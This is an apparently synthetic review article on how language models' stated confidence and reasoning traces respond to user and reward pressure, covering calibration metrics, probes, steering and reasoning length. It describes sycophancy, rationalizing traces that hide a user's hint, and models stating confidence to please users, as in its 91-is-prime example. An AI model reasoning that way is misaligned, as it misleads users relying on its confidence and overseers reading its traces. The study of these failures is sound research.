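# Calibration of stated confidence in language-model reasoning under user and reward pressure

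## What it means for stated confidence to match accuracy

Large language models can state how confident they are in an answer, as a number ("90%") or in words ("almost certain"). Someone who cannot check the answer may use this stated confidence to decide whether to act on the answer or look further. Stated confidence is useful only to the extent that it matches how often the model is right, and researchers call this match calibration. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer. Both the reasoning and the stated confidence may change when the user or the training reward favors a particular answer.

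Suppose a user asks a model whether 91 is prime and adds, "I'm pretty sure it is." The model writes that 91 is odd, that its digits add up to 10 so 3 does not divide it, that it does not end in 0 or 5, and that it therefore has no small divisors. It answers that 91 is prime, with 90% confidence, but 91 is 7 times 13. The text the model writes on the way to its answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The 90% is its stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence in the literature. The user's remark is an example of user pressure, which is anything in the conversation that shows which answer the user favors, from a mild opinion like this one to repeated insistence.

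Pressure can also come from outside the conversation. Reward pressure is a training signal or a stated grading rule that favors a conclusion, or a manner of speaking, for reasons other than truth. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) explicitly rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model got 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 point for contradicting the planted answer, got 0.2 for hedging, and got up to 0.5 more for words of high certainty. Sahoo measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, not by asking the model to state it, and found a change in calibration too small to distinguish from chance. If the model in the exchange about 91 had been trained on ratings by people who like agreement, it would have been under both kinds of pressure.

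Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so measuring it takes many questions. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence. The answer in this exchange could be one of those, so the exchange alone does not show that 90% was a bad estimate.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, state the condition for perfect calibration in a form that amounts to

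$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Models deviate from this standard by different amounts and in different ways, and researchers use several measures of the deviation. For $n$ answers, let $c_i$ be the stated confidence in answer $i$, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

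The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i.$$

The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for their confidence on several sets of questions. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, a gap of 9 points. Because the gap is a difference of averages, underconfidence on some answers can cancel overconfidence on others.

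Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids much of that cancellation. It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the distances, weighting each by the size $n_m$ of its group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence and what turned out to be true:

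$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

Discrimination, which is distinct from calibration, is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one.

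Three hypothetical models illustrate how much these measures can diverge. All three answer the same ten questions, getting the first seven right and the last three wrong, and differ only in their stated confidence.

| Questions | Answers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 6 and 7 | correct | 70% | 40% | 95% |
| 8 to 10 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 85% |

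| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 70% | 92% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | 0 | 22 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because it states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. But it states 70% for every answer, so its confidence can't help a user find the three errors. Model B has the same gap and the same ECE, but a user who rechecked only its 40% answers would find every error. Model B's AUROC is calculated from the 21 possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 6. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 18/21.

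Model C gives every correct answer higher confidence than every wrong one, but it is badly overconfident. Its seven answers at 95% confidence are all correct, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05. Its three answers at 85% are all wrong, a difference of 0.85. Its ECE is therefore 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. The gap between its average confidence and its overall accuracy is smaller, at 22 points, because slight underconfidence on the correct answers offsets part of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. Models A and C have nearly equal Brier scores for opposite reasons.

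A line of algebra explains what the Brier score adds. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model states $r$, the expected score is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is zero only when the model states the true probability. The Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the stated probability equals the true one. Some training methods use proper scoring rules as rewards. The second term remains even under perfect calibration, but it is smaller when a model can separate its near-certain answers from its doubtful ones, as Model B does. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a model can bring it to zero by always stating its average accuracy.

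Such cases also occur outside invented tables. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) points out that a system which guesses at random on two-way questions and always states 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) reports a similar result for GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When the prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.81. When the prompt asked for step-by-step working, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the answers right and stated 100% confidence in all of them, right or wrong. ECE fell to 0.064, which would look like a large improvement on its own, but AUROC fell to 0.5 because identical confidences cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

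ECE values are also harder to compare between studies than within one, because the result depends on how answers are grouped. If Model C's 85% and 95% answers fell into one group, its ECE would be 0.22 instead of 0.29. Michael and colleagues used ten groups of equal width and an extra group for answers at exactly 100%, whereas Sahoo used eleven groups with equal numbers of answers. Tian and colleagues squared the distances, which also changes the result.

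### Early work on stated confidence

Lin and colleagues introduced the idea of getting calibrated confidence from a model's words. Earlier work had mostly used the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text. These don't measure confidence in a claim, because a true claim that can be phrased in many ways may have a low probability in each phrasing. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each problem came with GPT-3's answer and a confidence label set to the model's measured accuracy on that type of problem. They then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. They concluded that a model can learn to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers and stays moderately calibrated on unfamiliar problems.

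The results varied by task. On questions with several correct answers, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.341 for a baseline that gave every answer the same probability. On multiplication and division, the baseline had about the same Brier score as the trained model (0.153 against 0.155) and less than half its calibration error, much as Model A would.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, measured models' confidence in two ways. The researchers showed a model one of its own proposed answers and recorded the probability it gave to the word "True". They also trained a separate output to predict, before any answer, whether the model would get the question right. Both numbers are internal quantities that users don't see, and they may differ from the confidence the model would state. The larger models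 were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and calibration improved with size. The researchers concluded that models can largely judge their own answers, though the trained predictor was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

By 2023 the models in wide use had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer, and there were signs that this training damaged the calibration of their internal probabilities. Tian and colleagues tested whether asking models to state their confidence would give better calibration, and for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude it usually did. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, against 0.140 for probabilities estimated by sampling its answers repeatedly. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability,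 often improved calibration much further. Asking for a chain of thought did not improve it.

Xiong and colleagues were more pessimistic about similar models. Stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and they suggested that the models were imitating how people express confidence. GPT-4, the best model they tested, had an average AUROC of 0.627 over eight datasets. Better prompts reduced ECE but did little for discrimination. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with another imperfect signal, while Xiong and colleagues compared it with what a user would need, so stated confidence could be the better available signal and still be a poor one.

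Newer models trained to reason at length are usually better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary models built on the same foundations, using six sets of questions, and found better calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons. The trivia results are the clearest evidence, because long reasoning adds little accuracy there. One reasoning model got 72.7% right and its ordinary counterpart 71.8%, but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. The difference in ECE came almost entirely from stated confidence, as the ordinary model had placed more than four fifths of its answers in the top two of ten confidence levels.

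Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models. In their test, LifeEval, models receive a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then estimate the age at death and the chance that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance is calculated from life tables. Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models, although the two groups' age estimates scored nearly the same. The chat group included smaller models, so this comparison is less controlled than the matched pairs of Yoon and colleagues. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025. Reasoning models are not well calibrated on every task. The reasoning model with the ECE of 0.042 had an ECE of 0.195 on a second, harder set of factual questions.

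These studies hardly examine pressure. The exception is one of several techniques that Xiong and colleagues tried. They gave the model misleading remarks of the form "I think the answer might be ..." and counted how often it kept its answer, reasoning that a confident model, like a confident person, would stick to its answer. They used this count in place of stated confidence, so the experiment did not show how the remarks affected stated confidence.

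### Separating inflated confidence from lost accuracy

Pressure can spoil calibration in more than one way, and the overconfidence gap makes it easy to take the cause apart. Since the gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, any change in it obeys

$$\text{change in gap} = \text{change in mean confidence} - \text{change in accuracy}.$$

Suppose that without pressure a model's mean confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 75%, a gap of 5 points. When users suggest wrong answers, its confidence stays at 80% but its accuracy falls to 50%, so the gap grows to 30 points. Calibration is much worse, entirely because the model has become less accurate.

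| Condition | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Accuracy lost, confidence unchanged | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Confidence inflated, accuracy unchanged | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| Both lower by the same amount | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

Only the third row shows inflated confidence in the strict sense. Inflated confidence alone could not have produced the 30-point gap, because confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the gap at 75% accuracy is at most 25 points. In the last row, the model gives a third fewer correct answers, but the gap is unchanged. If a study of pressure reports only ECE or only the gap, readers can't tell these cases apart. They need mean confidence and accuracy reported separately, with and without the pressure.

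The gap between confidence and accuracy can grow even without pressure. In LifeEval, guesses had to fall within one year of the truth in the hardest version and within twenty in the easiest. Average confidence was 34.2% on the hardest and 80.5% on the easiest, while the true chance of success was 9.6% and 92.0%. Confidence fell less than accuracy as the task got harder, so the gap (confidence minus accuracy) rose by 36.1 points, from −11.5 (underconfidence) to 24.6 (strong overconfidence). Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. User pressure can have the same result, because anything that lowers a model's accuracy will increase the gap unless confidence falls equally far.

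Mean confidence can also stay the same when a model's confidence in particular answers changes a lot. If a model gives one answer at 80% confidence and then, after the user states an opinion, gives the opposite answer at 80%, its stated confidence has not changed. But the probability it gives its first answer has fallen from 80% to at most 20%.

### Motivated conclusions and the paired test

None of these measures shows why a model gave the answer the user wanted. In the exchange about 91, the model may have agreed because of the user's remark or because it is poor at finding factors. An experimenter can tell these apart by asking the same question with and without the pressure, keeping everything else the same. If the model also calls 91 prime when nobody has offered an opinion, its answer is independent agreement, meaning that it matches the favored answer but the model would have given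 it anyway. If the model without the remark goes on to try 7, finds 13 and answers "not prime", the remark changed its answer.

An answer is a motivated conclusion if the model gives it only because it is favored and the trace also contains an argument for it on the merits. The trace about 91 fits this definition because it tests 2, 3 and 5, stops before 7, which would have shown that 91 is not prime, and does not mention the user. If the trace had read "the user seems sure, so I will go with prime", the model would have been deferring openly. Open deference may be sensible, or it may be sycophancy, which is moving further towards a user's view than that view warrants as evidence.

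The term "motivated reasoning" comes from psychology. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, apply the term to language models in much the sense used here, which does not depend on the model wanting anything. They study traces and internal activations. When they add a hint favoring one option to a multiple-choice question, models may switch to that option and write a trace that justifies it without acknowledging the hint.

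Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a single pair of runs proves little. The answer might have changed the second time even without the remark. Repeating the runs with and without the remark lets us compare rates. Suppose a model calls 91 prime in 2 of 20 runs without the remark and in 15 of 20 with it. If the remark never pushes the model the other way, then about 13 of those 15 answers depended on it, though we can't tell from the counts which 13.

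The definition doesn't depend on whether the favored answer is true. For example, a user might correctly say that 91 is not prime, and a model that would otherwise have got it wrong might switch to that answer and then construct an argument for it. Over many such questions, the pressure would raise accuracy, and if stated confidence didn't change, an overconfident model would become better calibrated.

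## Where a reasoning trace expresses confidence

In the exchange about 91, the model stated 90% confidence, and its trace also conveyed confidence by presenting each step as fact, without "probably" or "let me check". An experimenter with access to the model could also estimate its confidence from the probability it gave the word "prime", from how often it gave the same answer when asked again, or from its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. These measures often disagree, so a study's conclusion about pressure can depend on which one it uses.

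### Five measures of confidence

The table gives an invented example value for each measure in the exchange about 91. The 75% comes from the earlier assumption that the model calls 91 prime in 15 of 20 runs.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Exchange about 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number or a verbal level | 90% |
| Decisiveness of the trace | Count hedges, or have another model rate the wording from 0 to 1 | 1.0 |
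| Answer-token probability | Read the probability of "prime" at the point where the model answers | 99% |
| Agreement across samples | Run the question many times and count matching answers | 75% |
| Activation reading | Fit a formula that predicts correctness from activations | 35% |

Researchers use token probabilities, agreement and activation readings as estimates of a model's internal confidence, although the three don't measure the same thing.

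Stated confidence is the easiest kind to obtain because it requires no access to the model's internals. The model states it before solving the problem under some prompts and afterwards under others, which affects how to interpret one of the main results below.

Hedges in the trace are harder to interpret. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) builds an uncertainty score from the balance between hedging words and verification words, with a separate word list for each model because models express doubt differently. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), a study of models classifying classroom talk, words such as "might" and "could" were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. But a hedge doesn't show that the model could still change its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), sentences opened with "wait" or "but" about as often after the model had settled on its answer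 as before.

Answer-token probabilities are a much less meaningful measure of confidence after a reasoning trace. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare them with stated confidence, but noticed that once a trace contains a line like "therefore the answer should be C", that line biases the probability of C. The 99% in the table has this bias, since any model that has just argued that 91 is prime will probably write "prime". The wording just before the answer also matters. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) measures the probability of the same answer after different lead-ins, such as "Answer:" and "Guess:", and finds that the lead-in can determine whether token probabilities or stated confidence look better.

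Agreement across samples avoids that problem because each run produces its own trace. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this measure is coarse, since ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. Under pressure, agreement also depends on which prompt the experimenter repeats. In the exchange about 91, agreement on "prime" is 75% when the prompt includes the user's remark and 10% when it doesn't.

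To read confidence from activations, researchers usually fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts whether an answer is correct. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) shows that the probe's prediction can differ from stated confidence. A reasoning model stated a confidence of 90 for a wrong answer to a factual question, while a probe on the activations between trace and answer was well calibrated across four sets of questions. The researchers then trained models to state confidence in line with the probe. For Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones. The experiment involved no user pressure. It shows that the activations contained information about accuracy, though a probe can find information that the model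 doesn't use when it states a number.

### Calibration, faithful expression and faithful traces

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Faithful expression is how closely the confidence a model expresses, in a number or in its wording, matches its internal confidence. This differs from the faithfulness of a trace, which is whether the trace reflects what led to the answer.

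Any of these can hold without the others. If a model has 90% internal confidence on questions it gets right half the time, and states 90%, it expresses its confidence faithfully but is badly calibrated. A model that always states its average accuracy, as Model A did, is perfectly calibrated, but it does not express its internal confidence faithfully if that confidence varies from question to question. If the user's remark changed the answer about 91, the trace is unfaithful whatever confidence the model states, because the trace omits the remark. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, therefore scores sycophancy separately in the answer and in the trace. An answer that moves from the truth towards the user's wrong belief counts as sycophantic even when the trace shows no sycophancy.

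Pressure can change a model's internal confidence or only the confidence it reports. Suppose users suggest answers to 100 questions, and only 40 of the suggestions are correct. Two models adopt every suggestion and state 80% confidence each time. Model D's internal confidence in the suggested answers rises from 40% to 80%, and it reports the new value accurately. Model E's internal confidence stays at 40%, and only its report changes.

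| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence without the suggestion | 40% | 40% |
| Internal confidence with the suggestion | 80% | 40% |
| Stated confidence with the suggestion | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Overconfidence gap | 40 points | 40 points |
| Stated minus internal confidence | 0 | 40 points |

The overconfidence gap, ECE, Brier score and AUROC are the same for both models, because all four depend only on stated confidence and correctness. Comparing answers with and without the suggestion wouldn't distinguish them either. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as an answer change caused by the user's stated belief, and both models are sycophantic by that definition.

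Because of this difference, getting Model E to state its internal confidence would remove its overconfidence but do nothing for Model D's. The difference also affects whether the change was reasonable. If 80 of the 100 suggestions had been correct, Model D would have updated sensibly on good advice. Model E would have been just as well calibrated, but only because the number it gave to please the user happened to match the suggestions' accuracy.

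Telling the two models apart requires a measure of internal confidence that works under pressure, and the obvious measures may fail. If both models write traces that argue for the suggested answer, the answer-token probability will be near 100% for both. If the suggestion stays in the prompt, agreement across samples will also be 100%, since both models always adopt it. A probe could do better, but a reading of 80% on Model D's answers, of which only 40% are correct, would be ambiguous. Model D's internal estimate may have changed, or a probe fitted on ordinary questions may not work when the prompt includes a user's opinion. Probes for detecting motivated conclusions measure something different and need their own tests.

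### Decisive language in long traces

Most research on faithful confidence expression has used short answers. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, presented at ICML, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) extended this research to whole reasoning traces. They measured the wording of traces and three kinds of internal confidence in seven models, using five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law and general reasoning. They didn't analyze stated confidence numbers or apply user pressure.

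After each trace was divided into steps, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how decisive each step sounded from 0 to 1. The rating prompt included example scores, such as 0.689 for a sentence saying that someone "was probably born in" a French town and 1.0 for "The answer is 100." On short statements, the ratings correlated with human judgments at 0.884.

They estimated the internal confidence of each step in three ways:

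- DeepConf looks at the five likeliest next words or word pieces at each point in the text. It is high when the model gives nearly all the probability to one of them and very little to the rest.
- The recurrent confidence chain (RCC) combines the probabilities of the words the model wrote with its activations, and carries confidence over from earlier steps. Doubt early in a trace can therefore lower the confidence of later steps.
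- Sampling consistency restarts the model ten times from the same point in the trace. It is the share of continuations that a judge finds consistent with the original step.

If a step has decisiveness $D$ and internal confidence $C$, its faithfulness is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|.$$

A step whose wording expresses 0.9 confidence and whose internal confidence is 0.6 would score 0.7. Gani and colleagues summarized a set of questions by grouping traces by internal confidence and averaging the groups, giving more weight to groups that covered a wider range of confidence.

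The two reasoning models that the researchers tested most fully had summary scores between about 0.65 and 0.79, which the researchers call moderate. These scores are hard to interpret on their own. A model whose internal confidence always lay between 0.65 and 0.80 could use wording that conveys 0.72 confidence at every step and still score above 0.9. DeepConf also has no natural upper limit, so the researchers divided it by 8 to fit it between 0 and 1, and a different divisor would have changed the scores. It is more informative to compare models or conditions using the same estimator.

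Faithfulness, or how well a trace's wording matches the model's internal confidence, was largely independent of accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, got 62.8% right on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 6.3% on HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of expert questions. Its average decisiveness fell only from 0.834 on AIME to 0.680 on HLE. Its internal confidence also fell, by between 0.05 and 0.18 depending on the estimator, and its faithfulness scores barely changed.

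The choice of estimator mattered more. For QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, average internal confidence on HLE was 0.820 by RCC and 0.607 by DeepConf. Across the study, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.631 with DeepConf at the level of whole traces, but only 0.104 with sampling consistency. DeepConf may agree best with the wording partly because it is computed from word probabilities. This is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to tell Model D from Model E, because the answer could change with the estimator.

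Gani and colleagues also tested how reasoning training affects the wording. They compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on long mathematics and science traces from DeepSeek-R1. The results below are for SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, with internal confidence measured by RCC.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness score | Median length in tokens |
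|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning-tuned | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 | 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning-tuned | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 | 8,100 |

The tuned models wrote traces full of hesitation and self-correction, but their internal confidence hardly changed. Confidence measured by DeepConf rose slightly for Llama and fell somewhat for Qwen, and both changes were much smaller than the drop in decisiveness. The tuned models may have learned to imitate the hesitation in DeepSeek-R1's traces without becoming less certain. Prompts that had improved faithful expression in ordinary models raised the reasoning models' accuracy but left their faithfulness scores about the same.

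These results are compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence. Yoon and colleagues compared the confidence number a model gives at the end with its accuracy, whereas Gani and colleagues compared the wording of the trace with the model's internal confidence. A model could hedge throughout its trace as a matter of style and still finish with a well-calibrated number.

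### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines why stated confidence is often poor even when activations contain good information about accuracy. The study measured stated confidence and activations in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four sets of questions and no user pressure.

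They first used two separate prompts, one asking the model only to solve a problem and the other asking only how confident it was that it could. They fitted one linear probe to predict how often the model solved each problem over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. Both probes worked, and in Qwen2.5-7B the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured success rate.

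Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. But directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are often nearly perpendicular by chance, and two probes can overlap in ways that a single comparison misses. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and refitted the confidence probe. The refitted probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power, which is stronger evidence that the model represents confidence and accuracy separately.

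They then tested whether the confidence direction affects the model's stated confidence by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text. Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 45.3% on mathematics problems without steering, 18.2% with the strongest negative steering and 85.8% with the strongest positive steering. Steering can therefore raise or lower stated confidence without any new evidence about the problem. Model E would need a mechanism of this sort, although the experiment doesn't show that user pressure acts through it.

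Steering can also improve calibration. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then steered the model's stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures use the average of 50 confidence statements per question, so a single statement would be less reliable. Miao and Ungar conclude that stated confidence is poorly calibrated because the model fails to read out information it already has.

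Miao and Ungar again compared a confidence direction with an accuracy direction, each computed as the difference between average activations for high and low values. The cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked the model to solve the problem and state its confidence together. In the latter case, activations associated with higher stated confidence pointed away from those associated with success. They call this the reasoning contamination effect.

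The experiment doesn't fully support the name. The joint prompt told the model to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem, and the researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either, so no reasoning trace existed yet. The reversal might come from preparing to do two tasks at once, and it doesn't show that a long trace distorts a confidence stated after it. The published comparison of directions also comes from a single model, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

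A model may evaluate an answer as it finishes writing it, and Miao and Ungar took their readings too early to capture this. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a question with its own answer and then asked for a confidence level, mostly without letting it reason. Information about confidence appeared in the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the request for a rating. When they replaced these activations with those from a question on which the model had low confidence, its stated confidence fell, though the question and answer were unchanged. The original activations also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone.

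### Whether decisions follow stated confidence

It is less clear what that evaluation tracks. In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models for an answer and a confidence rating. The models later saw the answer again and could either commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or say "I don't know". Kumaran tested four reasoning models on four question sets, keeping their traces in view throughout, and used AUROC to measure how well stated confidence predicted this choice and how well it predicted correctness. Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC difference of 0.16.

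Stated confidence can be an estimate of correctness even if it predicts whether a model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. If a model commits whenever its estimate is above some threshold, the estimate will predict that choice very well. It will predict correctness less well, since even a good estimate leaves uncertainty about each answer. To test this explanation, Kumaran took non-reasoning models and removed the part of stated confidence that calibrated token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but for correctness the median was 0.49, about chance. Stated confidence therefore seems to include something like readiness to stand by an answer, separate from the evidence for it. The case is weaker for reasoning models, because token probabilities after a trace are a poor guide to the evidence.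 In four of seven comparisons, they predicted correctness less well than stated confidence did.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, seem to find the opposite. They told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost $\lambda$ points and declining to answer earned nothing. With confidence $c$, the expected score for answering is $c - (1-c)\lambda$, so answering pays only when

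$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, about 91% for 10 points and 99% for 100 points. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. On HLE, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67% at penalties of 10 points or more, but its decisions matched the rule only 25.6% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

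Stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either. This is the right behavior for calibration, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is correct, though Wang and colleagues count it as a failure to take the penalty into account. They also found that applying the threshold rule to the models' stated confidence would have improved every model's score on HLE, and take this as a sign that the confidence was useful. For GPT-5-mini, the average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, would have risen from −0.537 to −0.087. But much of the improvement may come from answering less often, since declining every question would have scored zero, which is better than any of the ten models achieved with the rule.

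The two studies can both be right. Kumaran asked which answers a model withholds under fixed instructions, and these tended to be the ones with low stated confidence. Wang and colleagues asked whether the confidence cutoff for answering moves when mistakes are penalized more heavily, and it hardly did. This limits how well a model's decisions to answer or withhold can serve as a check on its stated confidence in studies of pressure. A model that answers nearly everything will commit to a user's suggestion whether its internal confidence has risen, as in Model D, or stayed low, as in Model E.

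### Rounded numbers and small shifts

Stated confidence is also a coarse measure. On LifeEval, the test about age at death, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidence reports from non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, against 61.1% for reasoning models. Models differed widely within each group. Among reasoning models, the figure was 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 but 18.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 48.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a non-reasoning model. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were rounded this way, so the rounding arises when models put confidence into words.

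Rounding makes ECE depend more on how researchers group answers. Suppose a model states confidence of 85%, 90% and 95% for 100 answers each, and gets 80, 100 and 85 of them right. With a separate group for each value, ECE is 0.083. With groups ten points wide, the answers at 90% lie on a boundary. Grouping them with those at 95% gives an ECE of 0.017, and grouping them with those at 85% gives 0.050. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) repeats its ECE calculations with different groupings for this reason, and notes that AUROC is less sensitive because it uses no groups. Rounding still affects AUROC a little, because it gives the same confidence to answers that a finer scale would separate.

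Rounding can hide a small effect of pressure or exaggerate it. Suppose a user's remark raises internal confidence by 2 points on every question, and the model rounds to the nearest 5. A rise from 83% to 85% leaves the report at 85%, while a rise from 86% to 88% changes it from 85% to 90%. If the original values are spread evenly, 40% of the reports rise by 5 points and the rest don't change, so the average still rises by 2 points, which an experiment with many questions could detect. But if the original values are all close to 83%, no report changes, and if they are all close to 86%, every report rises by 5 points.

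Changes in stated confidence are even harder to measure when a model uses only one or two values. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 for numerical confidence on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, more than 98% of its reports were 100, so pressure could not have raised them noticeably. Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of stated values further. Averaging repeated reports on the same question helps only if the reports vary, so for a model that always states 100%, an experimenter would have to ask on a different scale or measure confidence another way.

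## Whether longer reasoning makes models overconfident

Some researchers conclude that longer reasoning makes models overconfident, and others that it improves their calibration. They disagree partly because "longer" means different things in different studies. With a longer trace, the model in the exchange about 91 might have tried 7 and found the factor, or it might have added more reasons to think that 91 is prime and finished at 97% confidence instead of 90%.

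### Four comparisons

A study can compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, long traces with short traces from the same model, or early points with late points in a single trace. It can also vary the reasoning budget, which is how much reasoning text a model may or must produce before answering.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and ordinary models | The questions, and sometimes the underlying model | Training, style, willingness to decline |
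| Long and short traces of one model | The model and its instructions | Difficulty of the questions |
| Large and small reasoning budgets | The model and the questions | What the extra reasoning contains |
| Late and early points in one trace | The model, the question and the text so far | Effects of interrupting the model |

Difficulty confounds comparisons of long and short traces, because models tend to write more about questions they find hard. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with short traces, at 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and 100 hard questions with long traces, at 75% confidence and 50% accuracy. Confidence is 20 points lower on the long traces, but it exceeds accuracy by 25 points there, compared with 5 points on the short traces. One researcher could report that long reasoning makes the model cautious, and another that it makes the model overconfident. Neither result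 would show that length has an effect, because making the model write twice as much about the easy questions might not change its confidence or accuracy.

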